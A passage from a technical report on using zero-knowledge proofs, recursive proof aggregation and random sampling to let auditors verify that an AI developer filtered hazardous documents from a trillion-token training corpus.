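The stronger argument for rerunning the classifier is that making a proof takes much more computation. In tests by Liang and colleagues, proving a block took 40.9 seconds, about 450 times as long as recomputing it. Even with Solberg's much faster prover, the overhead was still more than 40-fold. If a single auditor is allowed to see everything, running the classifier a second time takes the least computation overall. For the pipeline of O'Brien and colleagues, that would take another day and a half on 80 GPUs. A proof would save computation only if dozens of auditors would otherwise each repeat the whole run, and they might well agree to share one result.

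Such proofs are therefore worthwhile mainly when the model or the text must stay secret. South and colleagues similarly see no need to prove a benchmark claim about a widely available model, since others can repeat the test. The protocol of Liang and colleagues hides neither the model nor the input, and verification requires reading about 2 MB of intermediate values for each block. A developer that wanted to keep its text private would need a different protocol.

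Developers willing to share their data with a few outsiders, but not with the public, could also use replicated execution. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* describes this method, in which several parties run the same computation and a referee settles any disagreement. It needs only one of the parties to be honest, but nobody can verify the result alone, so the public would have to believe that at least one was.

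### Disputes and small additions

Separate proofs make much more sense when only a few documents are in question. South and colleagues propose a system of challenges, in which a user who doubts one of a model's outputs can demand a proof of it. The same could work for a filter. If an auditor asked about the document at a particular position in the hash tree, the developer could run the committed classifier on the committed text and generate a proof then, without having prepared one in advance. At the rates Sun and colleagues report for OPT-350M, this would take 111 seconds of GPU time and produce a 144 kB proof.

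Owners who think the filter wrongly removed their work could also challenge the developer. If the developer has committed to the raw corpus, it can prove that a removed document scored above the threshold. South and colleagues suggest that, to discourage pointless requests, challengers could pay for the proofs they demand and receive a reward if the developer fails to produce a valid one.

A successful answer covers only the document in question. Like the clean-corpus statement, it doesn't show that the developer ran the classifier before training.

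The developer could also deny that a document was in the corpus. An ordinary hash tree lets the developer prove that a document is present, but not that it is absent. If the commitments include secret random numbers, the document's owner can't search the published hashes for a copy either. Challenges therefore work best when both sides agree that the document is in the corpus, or when the auditor chooses a position in the tree instead of a particular document.

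Separate proofs also work well for additions to a finished corpus. If a developer licenses 10,000 more documents, each no longer than 2,048 tokens, proving them would take about 13 days on one GPU at the same rates. The proofs would take up 1.4 GB, and an auditor could check them all in under two hours.

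## One proof for the whole corpus

A billion separate proofs would take up around 200 terabytes, which is too much for most people to download or check. If the developer could instead publish one proof of a few megabytes, anyone could download it with the model and check it on a laptop. Solberg considers a single compact proof right for ordinary users, since Sable's proofs of more than 100 MiB suit only an auditor.

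A single proof can also include completeness in its statement, whereas a verifier who receives a billion proofs has to work out whether any are missing. Secrecy is easier too, because only the final proof, which leaves the developer's machines, has to be zero-knowledge. The developer can use a faster prover that isn't zero-knowledge for the intermediate proofs. Solberg plans to extend Sable in this way.

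### Why one piece is too large

A prover would run out of memory long before it could fit every document into a single batch to produce one proof. For one sequence of 16,384 tokens through Qwen2.5-32B, Sable's prover commits to 638 billion values and makes 720 billion lookups, which need 726 separate tallies. The full set of intermediate values takes up several terabytes, while Solberg's machine had 96 GB of GPU memory and 214 GB of main memory.

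Sable can prove a 16,384-token sequence only because it never holds more than one layer of the network in memory at a time. The prover first commits to each layer's values in order, from text to output, and keeps only the numbers that pass from one layer to the next. After the random challenges are known, it works back through the layers and recomputes the values it discarded. Even so, the 16,384-token proof needed 72 GiB of GPU memory and 175 GiB of main memory. With a 32,768-token sequence, the prover ran out of GPU memory on the first pass.

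If the developer extended this trick by passing the documents through memory one after another, the proof would fit on the machine but would be very large. Each of Sable's columns holds at most about 8.4 million committed values, and opening a column at 153 random places adds about 2.4 kB to the proof. At the rate Solberg measured for four 4,096-token sequences, a trillion tokens would fill 2.3 trillion columns, and the proof would be nearly 6 petabytes. A classifier that needed a tenth as many values per token would still give a proof of more than 500 terabytes, larger than the bundle of separate proofs.

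The developer therefore has to split the corpus into batches, prove each batch, and join the results.

### Proofs that check other proofs

Checking a proof is itself a computation. A developer can run the verifier's program on a finished proof and then prove that the program accepted it. This is called recursion, and it goes back to Valiant's work of 2008 on incrementally verifiable computation. With four batches, it works like this:

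1. The developer makes a leaf proof for each batch, P1 to P4.
2. It makes a proof A of the statement "I know proofs for batches 1 and 2, and the verifier's program accepts both". It makes a similar proof B for batches 3 and 4.
3. It makes a proof C that the program accepts A and B.
4. It publishes C and can delete the rest.

If P3 were invalid, the program would reject it, so the developer could not make B and therefore could not make C. Proof C covers twice as many batches as A, but both are proofs about running a verifier's program twice, so they can be the same size. Adding more levels to the tree doesn't make the final proof longer. The method is worthwhile only if checking a proof takes far less computation than the work the proof covers, because the developer has to prove the checking too.

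*Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* applies recursion within a single run of DeepSeek-V3, a language model with 671 billion parameters. The design cuts each large matrix into short segments, proves each segment separately, and merges the proofs in a binary tree. A proof based on an elliptic curve uses arithmetic modulo one prime, but checking it requires arithmetic modulo another, so the design uses a pair of curves, Tick and Tock, each suited to checking proofs made on the other. The main proof uses Tick, and a compact wrapper on Tock verifies it before the next merge.

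The same design lets the developer reuse the proof about a weight matrix for many inputs, which would suit a filter very well. But each matrix check depends on a random number z, so reusing the weight proof means reusing z. If the developer knew z before fixing the classifier's intermediate results, it could choose false results that would pass the check. Before learning z, the developer would therefore have to commit to the intermediate results for every document that shares the weight proof.

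### Folding claims before proving them

With plain recursion, the developer has to prove a complete run of the verifier's program for every proof it joins. With folding, the developer avoids most of this work by merging two claims before proving either. Kothapalli, Setty and Tzialla introduced the technique in *Nova* (2021).

Suppose two documents each involve one multiplication, 2 × 3 = 6 and 4 × 5 = 20, and the developer wants to replace the two claims with one. It could multiply the first set of numbers by 10 and add the second, which gives 24, 35 and 80. But 24 × 35 is 840, so the combined numbers don't form a correct multiplication. *Nova* therefore uses a looser form of the claim:

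a · b = μ · c + e.

An ordinary multiplication has μ = 1 and e = 0. We write the second document's numbers as a′, b′ and c′, and the merge goes as follows.

1. The developer computes t = ab′ + a′b − c − c′ = 10 + 12 − 6 − 20 = −4 and commits to it.
2. The verifier picks a random γ, say 10.
3. The developer multiplies the first claim by γ and adds the second. This gives 24 for a, 35 for b, 80 for c and 11 for μ. The new e is γt = −40.
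4. The merged claim is 24 × 35 = 11 × 80 − 40, and both sides equal 840.

If the developer had falsely given the second product as 21, the merged claim would hold only for t = −5 − 1/γ. The developer must commit to t before learning γ, so it would almost certainly fail.

A real network performs a very long list of multiplications for each document, and the developer merges two whole lists with the same γ. The merged list is no longer than either original, so the developer can merge it with a third document's list, and then a fourth's. Only the last merged list needs a full proof.

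The verifier sees only commitments to the numbers, so it must check each merge from the commitments alone. This is simple if adding two commitments gives a commitment to the sum. Elliptic-curve commitments have that property, but Sable's commitments are hash trees, which don't. A developer using Sable therefore could not fold its claims this way and would have to use recursion or change the commitments.

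### Folding in practice

*ZKTorch* (Chen, Tang and Kang, 2025) describes a prover for neural networks that relies on folding. It builds on Mira, an accumulation scheme, which folds proofs into a running total that someone checks at the end. Mira works only on the curve points that make up the commitments and proofs, whereas an earlier scheme, ProtoStar, also has to fold the values underlying the commitments. This would help considerably with a corpus spread over thousands of machines, because a machine could merge two results without fetching the activations behind them.

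Mira adds one new proof at a time to the running total, so merging n proofs takes n steps in a row. With 61 million batches and one second per step, that would take almost two years, however many machines the developer had. Chen and colleagues avoid this by treating a new proof as a running total with μ = 1 and e = 0. Any two totals can then merge, so the developer can arrange the merges in a tree and do all those on one level at the same time. They report that this made overall proving up to six times faster.

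ZKTorch builds networks from 20 basic operations, and the developer can fold the proofs for 13 of them, including matrix products and table lookups. The other seven, such as sorting checks and finding a maximum, appear in 18 of the 61 layer types ZKTorch supports. On a server with 64 threads and 4 TB of memory, ZKTorch took 599 seconds to prove GPT-2, while ZKML took 3,601 seconds on the same hardware.

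The most relevant test for a hazard filter is BERT, an older text model in the same family as ModernBERT. Proving a run of this 110-million-parameter model on a single token took 880 seconds. The proof was 4.88 MB and took 26.7 seconds to check. This method is far from practical for a thousand-token document, let alone a billion of them, although the prover ran on CPUs and GPUs might be much faster.

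These tests folded the operations within one run of a model. Another document would go through the same operations, so the developer could in principle keep folding from one document to the next. But the verifier also has to know that the developer did every fold correctly, and checking the folds directly would take work that grows with the corpus. The developer can instead prove the folding checks recursively. Each check takes only some hashing and a few curve operations, which is much less to prove than a complete verifier's program.

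### Pairing-based aggregation and batch arguments

SnarkPack (Gailly, Maller and Nitulescu, 2021) combines finished proofs without running a verifier's program inside another proof. It works with Groth16, a system whose proofs consist of three curve points. A verifier checks a Groth16 proof with an equation that uses pairings, operations that can test products of hidden numbers. All the equations have the same form, so the developer can multiply each by a different power of a random number and combine them into one. The developer then shows that it combined them correctly by repeatedly halving the list of proofs. Combining 61 million proofs would need only 26 halvings, each of which adds a fixed amount to the size of the final proof.

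The difficulty is that a verifier of the combined proof still has to read the public inputs of every original proof, which are the values each proof is about. If each batch's only public input were a 32-byte hash, the verifier would have to read about 2 GB of hashes for 61 million batches and confirm that the batches together made up the corpus. Groth16 also needs a trusted set-up for each computation, in which the participants generate secret numbers and must then destroy them.

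Theorists study the same task as "batch arguments", which prove that many inputs all satisfy one fixed circuit, using a proof much shorter than the combined witnesses. Choudhuri, Jain and Jin (2021) constructed one from a standard assumption about lattices, while most provers used in practice depend on stronger or idealised assumptions. Their proof grows only logarithmically with the number of inputs, but it also grows with the size of the circuit for one input. A hazard classifier may produce billions of intermediate values per document, so a single proof could be too large to publish. Nobody appears to have used a batch argument for a neural network.

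| Method | How the final proof grows | What the developer proves at each join | Main difficulty for a corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recursion | Hardly at all | A full verifier run for each proof joined | The verifier's program may be large |
| Folding with recursion | Hardly at all | A check that the fold was correct | Needs commitments that can be added |
| Pairing-based aggregation | With the logarithm of the number of proofs | A combined pairing equation | The verifier reads every public input |
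| Batch argument | With the logarithm of the number of documents, and with the circuit for one | No joins | One circuit is already very large |

With recursion, unlike pairing-based aggregation, the verifier has to read only a short summary of the public inputs. Each node in the recursive tree can process the public inputs of the proofs below it and pass a summary up. For a corpus, this advantage matters more than the difference in proof length.

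### What each node has to carry

Joining valid proofs doesn't show that they cover the corpus. A developer could make one proof about a harmless batch, join 61 million copies of it, and get a valid result. The summary passed up the tree has to make this impossible.

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) deals with the same problem for training steps. The proof of each step includes hashes of the model before and after the step. The developer can join two steps only if the final hash of the first matches the starting hash of the second, so it cannot skip or reorder steps. The proofs also include counters for different categories of training text. In one test, the policy allowed at most 5% medical examples per epoch (one pass through the data), and the proof showed that the developer had kept to the limit without revealing which examples it had used. A hash of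 the declared settings is also a public input, and the proof failed when the researchers changed the learning rate partway through.

A filter proof could use a similar summary with five parts:

- the corpus commitment, or the part of its hash tree that the node covers,
- the commitment to the classifier,
- the threshold t,
- the range of document numbers, from i up to but not including j,
- running counts, such as how many documents the classifier scored and how many scored at or above t.

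To join two nodes, the developer must prove that both nodes have the same classifier and threshold, and that the left range ends where the right one begins. The new node takes the combined range and the sum of the counts. Suppose a corpus of 64 documents has four leaves of 16 documents each. The first two have the ranges 0 to 16 and 16 to 32, so they join into 0 to 32. If the developer used the first leaf twice, the left range would end at 16 and the right one would begin at 0, so the join would fail. Leaving out a leaf would create a gap, so the join would fail too.

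The top node must cover the whole range from 0 to N, where N is the number of documents. The developer has to publish N as part of the corpus commitment before making the proof. Otherwise the developer could stop at a convenient point and claim the remaining entries are empty padding.

Each leaf must also prove that its documents are the committed ones. The developer can do this by rebuilding the hash tree as part of the proof tree, which takes less work than proving a separate hash path for each document. Each leaf hashes its documents, each join hashes the results from the two nodes below it, and the developer proves that the value at the top equals the published root. At 4 bytes per token, hashing the text of a 16,384-token leaf takes about a thousand compressions, the basic steps of a hash function, which here take in 64 bytes each. This is negligible next to the millions needed to check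 a leaf proof from Sable.

The counts depend on which statement the developer wants to prove. For the clean-corpus statement, the number of documents at or above the threshold must be zero. For the small-fraction statement, the final proof can show that this number is no more than f · N without revealing it. If a keyword list comes first, the nodes need separate counts for the documents that the list passed and those that went to the classifier, and the two must add to N.

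The exact-filter statement requires a second range, for positions in the retained corpus. A leaf that covers 16 raw documents and keeps 14 of them might fill positions 200 through 213, and the next leaf must then begin at 214. The developer can work out these positions in advance because it has already run the filter.

A long document's chunks may fall into different leaves. This matters little for the clean-corpus statement, which requires every chunk to score below the threshold. To prove the exact-filter statement, the developer must also justify each removal, so a node whose range ends in the middle of a document must record whether any of its chunks so far has reached the threshold.

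### A tree for a trillion tokens

The largest amount of text in any of Solberg's proofs is 16,384 tokens, or about 16 ordinary web documents. If each leaf covers that much text, a trillion tokens make about 61 million leaves, and a binary tree over them has 26 levels of joins.

A binary tree has almost as many joins as leaves, so the developer has to prove that it checked about 122 million proofs, 61 million from the leaves and nearly as many from the joins. Wider nodes reduce the number of joins, as the table shows.

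| Proofs joined at each node | Levels of joins | Nodes above the leaves | Proofs checked within the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 26 | 61 million | 122 million |
| 16 | 7 | 4.1 million | 65 million |
| 89 | 4 | 0.7 million | 62 million |

The last row matters because Solberg set Sable's soundness error to allow up to four levels of recursion. A binary tree would have more levels and need stricter settings, while a four-level tree would need at least 89 proofs per node. At the rates in Solberg's tests, a node that checked 89 leaf proofs would have to commit to about 3.2 trillion values for the hashing alone, five times as many as Sable's largest proof. The developer would face the same memory limits and have to split that node too.

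With a small hazard classifier, each leaf could cover more text. If the classifier needed a tenth as many values per token, a leaf could cover about 160,000 tokens, and the tree would have 6.1 million leaves and 23 levels. Cutting the number of leaves to a tenth removes only three levels but nine-tenths of the joins.

A tree also makes the corpus easier to change than a single undivided proof would. If a publisher withdraws an article, the developer can replace that entry with an empty one, prove the affected leaf again, and repeat the 26 joins between that leaf and the top. This requires keeping the neighbouring proofs at each level, and storing every leaf proof would take about 15 petabytes at Sable's sizes. The developer could instead keep only the nodes that cover about a thousand leaves each, but would then have to remake about a thousand leaf proofs for each withdrawal, less than one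 part in 50,000 of the original work.

### What joining adds to the prover's work

Akgül and colleagues report the most complete measurements of joining for a language model. They fine-tuned a small add-on to the model and proved each training step.

| Proof | Size | Time to check |
|---|---|---|
| One training step | 220 KB | 7.6 ms |
| 10,000 steps joined | 2.6 MB | 132 ms |
| Final proof for the whole run | 4.1 MB | 181 ms |

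Ten thousand separate proofs would have taken up 2.2 GB and required 76 seconds to check. Joining them into one took 8.7 minutes on four GPUs. Generating the separate proofs at the reported 16.8 seconds per step would take about 47 hours, so joining added only about 0.3% to the proving time. At the same joining rate, 61 million leaves would take four GPUs 37 days. More machines would shorten this proportionally until data transfer became the bottleneck, which happened beyond four GPUs in the reported tests.

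These results need independent confirmation. The researchers don't name the base model or the proof software, which they describe only as a modern system with built-in recursion. They also report 10,000 training steps, which is hard to reconcile with one epoch over a main training set of 200,000 examples in batches of 64. That would take about 3,100 steps. The results still give a rough indication of the overhead of joining proofs when the leaf proofs are small and quick to check.

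Sable's leaf proofs are about a thousand times larger, and most of the work in joining them would go into proving hash computations. Sable uses BLAKE3, a hash function designed for ordinary processors. It rotates 32-bit words and combines them with XOR, operations that have no simple equivalent in the arithmetic of a proof. Solberg's method splits each word into bytes and looks up XOR results in tables, which takes 5,344 committed values for each compression.

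In Solberg's measurements, proving a compression took 2.4 microseconds in blocks of about 65,000 and 1.3 microseconds in blocks of about 262,000. The paper's summary gives 2.8 microseconds. The table applies the lowest and highest of these figures to the compressions needed to check each type of leaf proof.

| Leaf | Compressions to check it | Extra proving time | Share of the leaf's own proving time |
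|---|---|---|---|
| One 4,096-token sequence | 4.2 million | 5.5 to 12 s | 6 to 13% |
| Four 4,096-token sequences | 6.8 million | 9 to 19 s | 3.5 to 7.5% |
| One 16,384-token sequence | 9.2 million | 12 to 26 s | 3 to 6.5% |

These figures cover only the hashing for one check of each leaf proof. The verifier also performs between 11 and 17 million multiplications in a larger number system, and Solberg hasn't yet built a way to prove those. An earlier estimate that included them put the first level of joins at about 10% of the proving time for a single 4,096-token sequence. Joins higher up the tree would add to this by an amount that depends on the size of the joined proofs, which nobody can measure until the system exists.

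The share falls as leaves grow because checking grows more slowly than proving. From the shortest to the longest inputs in Solberg's tests, the number of values the prover committed to for the text grew more than sevenfold, while the number of compressions needed for checking slightly more than doubled. A developer should therefore make each leaf as large as memory allows. This matters even more for a small classifier, since a leaf with little work in it would still take millions of compressions to check.

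Solberg has already cut the hashing for a 4,096-token proof from 17.8 million compressions to 4.2 million, partly by storing the values in fewer, longer columns. Replacing BLAKE3 with a hash function designed for proofs would cut the computation needed for recursion severalfold. Akgül and colleagues use two such functions, Poseidon and Rescue. Solberg avoids them because they would make the security of the whole proof depend on an additional assumption.

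So far, the proof of BLAKE3 is the only part of Sable's recursion that exists. Solberg still has to build the remaining arithmetic, the software that converts a verifier's run into a provable form, the zero-knowledge outer layers, and a final layer that shortens the proof. The compact proof for every user is still only planned for this prover. Recursion itself is well established, and Pickles, the recursive system behind the DeepSeek design, already runs in the Mina blockchain.

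If the estimates hold, joining would reduce petabytes of leaf proofs to a few megabytes that a laptop could check in under a second, and would add perhaps a tenth to the developer's proving time. The extra time is worthwhile for the verifier's sake, but joining does not reduce the work of producing the leaf proofs.

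## Proofs for a random sample of documents

Even if the developer combines its proofs, it still has to prove the classifier's score for every document. With sampling, it proves the scores of only a few thousand. It has to commit to the whole corpus before it learns which documents will be drawn, so any hazardous document it keeps might be one whose score it has to prove.

Let f be the fraction of retained documents that violate the rule by scoring at or above the threshold. One random draw picks an acceptable document with probability 1 − f, and m independent draws all do so with probability (1 − f)ᵐ. The chance of picking at least one violating document is therefore

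P = 1 − (1 − f)ᵐ.

For a 99% chance of drawing at least one violating document, (1 − f)ᵐ must equal 0.01, where f is the fraction of documents that violate the rule and m is the number drawn. This gives m = ln 0.01 / ln(1 − f), which is roughly 4.6/f when f is small. If one document in a thousand violates the rule, m is 4,603. If a violating document is drawn, the developer cannot make a valid proof for it and fails the audit.

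The sample size hardly depends on how large the corpus is, so a sample of 4,603 is enough for a corpus of one billion documents or 18 billion. At the rates Sun and colleagues measured for OPT-350M, generating proofs for the sample would take about six days on one GPU, compared with 3,500 GPU-years for a billion documents. The sample's proofs would total about 660 MB, and a verifier could check them in 45 minutes.

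The 99% figure is the chance that an audit like this finds a violation if one document in a thousand violates the rule. The probability that a corpus which passed has fewer violations than that is a different number, because it also depends on how likely the developer was to cheat.

Computer scientists have long used this method to check stored files. *Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession*, by Ateniese, Burns and colleagues, describes how a client can confirm that an untrusted server still has its file by challenging the server on random blocks. By the formula above, checking 459 random blocks would detect the loss of 1% of a file with 99% probability, however large the file. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) describes two systems, zkMLaaS and VeriML, that apply the same idea to training by proving only randomly chosen iterations.

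### A data claim fixed before training

The proposal by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues uses sampling to support a claim that a public classifier flags at most a certain fraction of the dataset. The developer includes a hash of this claim in the commitment it publishes before training, so it can't choose a more convenient limit after seeing the results. Once the sample is drawn, the developer opens the sampled documents and runs the classifier on each one inside the proof. The Hoeffding bound then turns the flagged fraction of the sample into a limit for the whole dataset. A developer would usually want to keep a hazard classifier secret, but sampling works the same way with a secret classifier that the developer has committed to.

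The proofs would run on a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which proves that a program ran correctly. The developer does the heavy computation on its own GPUs and passes the results to the program, which only checks them. The design covers the floating-point arithmetic that GPUs actually perform, and shortcuts such as sumcheck don't work with the rounding in that arithmetic. The program instead recomputes 4,605 random entries of each matrix product. If at least 1% of the entries are wrong, the chance that it misses them all is about 10⁻²⁰.

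That check may be too weak for a classifier. Wrong values for one token in a thousand affect only 0.1% of a matrix's entries, but they could change the score. Checking 4,605 entries would then have only a 99% chance of detecting the error in each matrix. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say that security is not a hard theorem when less than 1% of the entries are wrong.

The proposal is a design with cost estimates, without results from a prototype. The researchers measured how much bit-for-bit reproducibility slows training, which was 1.6% to 8.2% for a model with 7 billion parameters, but they assumed the proving speeds. They expect a deployable proof of concept to take about 36 months and list thirteen open problems. The riskiest is a proof of backpropagation, the step that works out how to adjust the weights during training. This proof is needed to show that the model trained on the committed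 dataset, but not to prove a document's score, because a classifier only runs forwards.

Manifund's *Postdoc work on building affordable zero-knowledge protocols* (2026) is a funding request for follow-up work by one of the three researchers. Other members of the team would build the prototypes. According to the request, the most likely failure is that no protocol turns out to be both robust against attack and affordable.

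### Why the Hoeffding bound needs a larger sample

For m draws, the Hoeffding bound says that the sample average falls short of the true average by t or more with a probability of at most e^(−2mt²). Suppose the sample contains no violations and the verifier wants to rule out a true fraction of f or more. The shortfall t is then f, and a 1% chance of error requires

m = ln 100 / (2f²).

For f = 0.1%, this is 2.3 million documents, 500 times as many as the 4,603 from the exact calculation. For one violation in a million, it is 2.3 trillion, more than two thousand times the number of documents in the corpus.

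The difference arises because the Hoeffding bound uses only the fact that each result lies between 0 and 1. It therefore has to hold for a fair coin, whose results vary as much as possible, and detecting a bias of a tenth of a percentage point in a coin takes millions of flips. Results that are almost always 0 vary much less. A single draw has variance f(1 − f), which is 0.25 for a fair coin and about 0.001 for a violation rate of 0.1%. The Chernoff bound takes the rate into account, and for a sample of m documents without violations it gives exactly (1 − f)ᵐ.

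Hoeffding's inequality is a reasonable choice for a claim such as "at most 30% of the corpus is code", where the sample will contain many code documents and the variance is close to that of a fair coin flip. A hazard filter is supposed to remove every document above the threshold, so an honest developer can expect a sample with no violations and use the exact test.

An honest developer may still have a few violations, for example because the proof uses rounded numbers and a borderline document scores slightly higher than it did in the original filter. If this affects one document in 10,000, the developer would fail 37% of the time, because a sample of 4,603 would contain at least one violation that often. The verifier could instead draw about 10,050 documents and allow up to three violations. This still catches a violation rate of 0.1% with 99% probability, but the honest developer fails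 only about 2% of the time. The number of allowed violations must be set before the draw.

### Committing before the draw

A developer who knew the sampled positions in advance could put harmless documents there and anything elsewhere. The developer must therefore commit to the corpus before the positions are chosen.

*zkLLMPoT* uses the same order to audit a trained model. The auditor first chooses a measure, such as the model's average prediction error, and a range of acceptable values. The developer commits to the weights before the auditor sends the test texts, because a developer who saw the texts first could train the model to do well on them. The developer then proves the model's result on the texts without revealing the weights.

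For models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 512 tokens of text, the reported proving time is 41 to 59 seconds, although this is the sum of separate benchmarks of each operation on synthetic inputs. Committing to the weights takes another 138 to 206 seconds, but the developer can reuse the commitment in later audits.

The result in *zkLLMPoT* applies only to the texts the auditor chose. A filter audit instead draws documents at random from a committed corpus, so the verifier can conclude something about the rest. The auditor in *zkLLMPoT* also knows the test texts, while sampled documents have to stay private. The verifier therefore sees only each document's position, and the developer puts the text and its hashes inside the proof. Akgül and colleagues also offer private sampling, which hides the positions. That could be useful if the order of the corpus would reveal where a document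 came from.

ZkAudit, an earlier system, comes closer to a filter audit because it covers the data as well as the model. As the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes it, the developer commits to both and proves that the model resulted from training on that data. Auditors can later request the output of any function of the committed data or model, with a proof that the developer computed it correctly. A hazard classifier applied to sampled documents would be one such function.

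### A random draw that nobody controls

If an auditor picks the positions directly, the public has to trust that the auditor didn't tell the developer beforehand or choose positions it knew were harmless. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues have the auditor commit to a random seed before training. The auditor reveals the seed only after the developer has published all its commitments, and a pseudorandom function turns it into the positions to check. *Slow and Steady* (2026), a paper on blockchains, describes the two general properties of commitments that this relies on. A commitment is hiding, so the developer can't learn the seed early, and binding, so the auditor can't change it later. An auditor who colludes with the developer could still leak the seed.

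The developer and several auditors can instead make the draw together. *Cryptocurrency Smart Contracts for Distributed Consensus of Public Randomness* (2019) explains the basic method for two people. Each commits to a random number, then both reveal their numbers and combine them with XOR, which gives a 1 wherever the two bits differ. If the numbers are 0110 and 1010, the result is 1100. One honest participant is enough to make the result random. Without the commitments, whoever revealed their number last could choose it to produce any result they wanted.

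The last participant to reveal their number still learns the result first, and can withhold the number if the result is unfavourable, hoping for a new draw. The same paper discusses time-lock puzzles as a remedy, which let the other participants recover the missing number by computing for, say, an hour. The rules of a filter audit can also count a developer's refusal as a failure.

A third option, which needs no auditor, is for the developer to hash its own corpus commitment and use the result as the seed, so anyone can recompute the positions. But the developer can then privately try many commitments until the sample misses every violation. Each new attempt requires recomputing only about 30 hashes, because changing the secret random number in one document's commitment changes the root and therefore the sample. If a sample has a 1% chance of missing every violation, the developer needs about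 100 attempts on average, which an ordinary computer can make in well under a second.

A larger sample prevents this. If the chance of missing every violation is below 2⁻¹²⁸, no feasible number of attempts will succeed. For a violation rate of 0.1%, that takes about 88,700 documents, 19 times as many as before.

The developer can keep the smaller sample if the seed comes from an outside source. *Applications of Certified Randomness* (2025) describes a public randomness beacon, which ideally publishes, at regular intervals, random numbers that nobody can predict or manipulate. The developer would publish its root and then use the beacon's first output after a set time as the seed.

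An existing blockchain can supply the seed, since the hash of the next block is hard to predict. But *Building Blocks of Sharding Blockchain Systems* (2021) warns that powerful miners, who produce the blocks, could withhold any block that gives a result they dislike. A verifiable delay function makes this much harder. It takes a fixed number of sequential steps to compute, however many processors someone has, but its output is quick to check. If the seed is the function's output for the block hash, the miner can't learn the seed until the block is too old to be accepted. Lenstra and Wesolowski's Unicorn applies a slow computation to numbers submitted by the public. The computation takes longer than the submission period, so even the last contributor can't predict the outcome.

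Even with a perfect beacon, a developer could publish a hundred roots and later present only the one that passed. If each root has a 1% chance of passing, there is a 63% chance that at least one will. The rules therefore have to count every published root. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues similarly count missing openings and late proofs as failures, never as reasons to draw again. If the rules did allow up to 100 roots, each sample would need a miss probability of one in 10,000. This takes 9,206 documents, only twice as many as for a single root.

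### Rarer violations

The sample has to grow as violations become rarer. The table gives the sample size needed for a corpus of a billion documents, and the chance that a sample of 4,603 would include a violation.

| Violating documents | Sample for 99% detection | Share of the corpus | Chance of detection with 4,603 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 4,603 | 0.0005% | 99% |
| 100,000 | 46,000 | 0.005% | 37% |
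| 10,000 | 460,000 | 0.05% | 4.5% |
| 1,000 | 4.6 million | 0.46% | 0.46% |
| 100 | 45 million | 4.5% | 0.05% |
| 10 | 369 million | 37% | 0.005% |
| 1 | 990 million | 99% | 0.0005% |

For the last few rows, it matters that the draw never picks the same document twice. If K of N documents violate the rule, a sample of m documents misses all of them with probability about (1 − m/N)ᴷ. With a single violating document this is 1 − m/N, so a 99% chance of catching it requires sampling 99% of the corpus. Sampling can therefore support the claim that only a small fraction of documents violate the rule, but never the claim that none do, because any document left out of the sample might violate it. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues similarly warn that checking k of T training steps catches a single carefully chosen bad step with a probability of only about k/T.

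A developer who knows the sample size can also decide how much risk to take. If the sample is 4,603 documents, the developer could keep a thousand hazardous documents with less than a 0.5% chance of discovery. This calculation does not cover whether training on those thousand documents would teach a model anything dangerous.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect claims about data to need denser sampling than claims about computing power. A few checks reveal a model larger than declared, because its weight matrices have the wrong shape, or a run longer than declared, because it produces extra network traffic. A hazardous document in the committed dataset leaves no such trace.

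The same arithmetic applies to text that a developer trained on but left out of the commitment. Their design checks random training inputs against the dataset root, and a developer that trained on α times as much text as it committed to would escape detection in Q checks with probability α^(−Q). Seven checks are enough to catch a doubling with 99% probability, and 49 are enough to catch 10% extra text with the same probability. If the extra text is a millionth of the committed text, this again takes 4.6 million checks.

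Sampling random tokens instead of random documents makes long hazardous documents easier to find. In a corpus of a billion documents and a trillion tokens, a thousand hazardous documents with 100,000 tokens each make up 0.0001% of the documents but 0.01% of the tokens. If the developer proves the score of the chunk around each sampled token, about 46,000 draws are enough, provided every chunk of those documents would score above the threshold. The developer would have to include document lengths in the hash tree to prove which document contains a given token. Sampling tokens also removes an easy way to dilute the corpus, which is to add or split off many very short harmless documents.

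### Sampling suspicious documents more heavily

A verifier can catch rare violations with fewer proofs by sampling more often from the documents most likely to contain them, such as those flagged by O'Brien and colleagues' keyword list.

Suppose 1,000 documents in a billion violate the rule. At the published rates, the list would flag about 86 million documents, including 980 of the violating ones, so about one in 88,000 flagged documents would be a violation. A random sample of about 404,000 flagged documents would catch at least one violation with 99% probability, while a sample from the whole corpus would need 4.6 million documents to do the same.

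The verifier needs to know which documents belong to the suspicious group. If the developer supplies the labels, it can mark hazardous documents as unsuspicious so that the verifier rarely checks them. The developer therefore has to prove that the labels are correct. It could prove the keyword counts for every document, or for a random sample of those it marked as unsuspicious. Catching one wrong label in a million would again take about 4.6 million proofs, though only of keyword searches. The method saves work only if proving a keyword search takes much less computation than proving a run of the classifier.

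The verifier should still draw some documents from the rest of the corpus. A developer who wanted to keep hazardous text could reword it to avoid the listed terms, and the extra draws from the suspicious group would then miss it.

### Repeated audits

Several auditors can sample the same committed corpus at different times. Ten audits of 4,603 documents have almost the same power as one audit of 46,030, so repetition doesn't reduce the proving work for a given level of assurance. But a later auditor can draw its own random sample without trusting the first auditor, and a regulator can start with a small sample and ask for more if it becomes suspicious.

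*Dynamic Audit Services for Integrity Verification* combines random sampling with periodic checks for files stored with an outside company. Those files can change or disappear between checks, but a committed corpus stays fixed, so periodic audits of a filter are more useful across successive models. If a developer keeps the same 100,000 hazardous documents in each of five corpora of a billion documents, and an auditor samples 4,603 documents from each corpus, the developer has a 90% chance of failing at least one audit.

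To answer later challenges, the developer has to keep every document and the secret random numbers in the commitments. For a trillion tokens, this takes about 4 TB, far less than the 81 TB that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues allow for storing 100 steps of a large model's weights. Text that the developer has to delete is a harder problem. If publishers withdraw 0.1% of the documents and missing openings count as failures, an honest developer would fail the next audit of 4,603 documents 99% of the time. Before that audit, it would need to publish a new root with empty entries in place of the withdrawn documents and show that nothing else had changed.

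## How much computing the proofs would take for a trillion tokens

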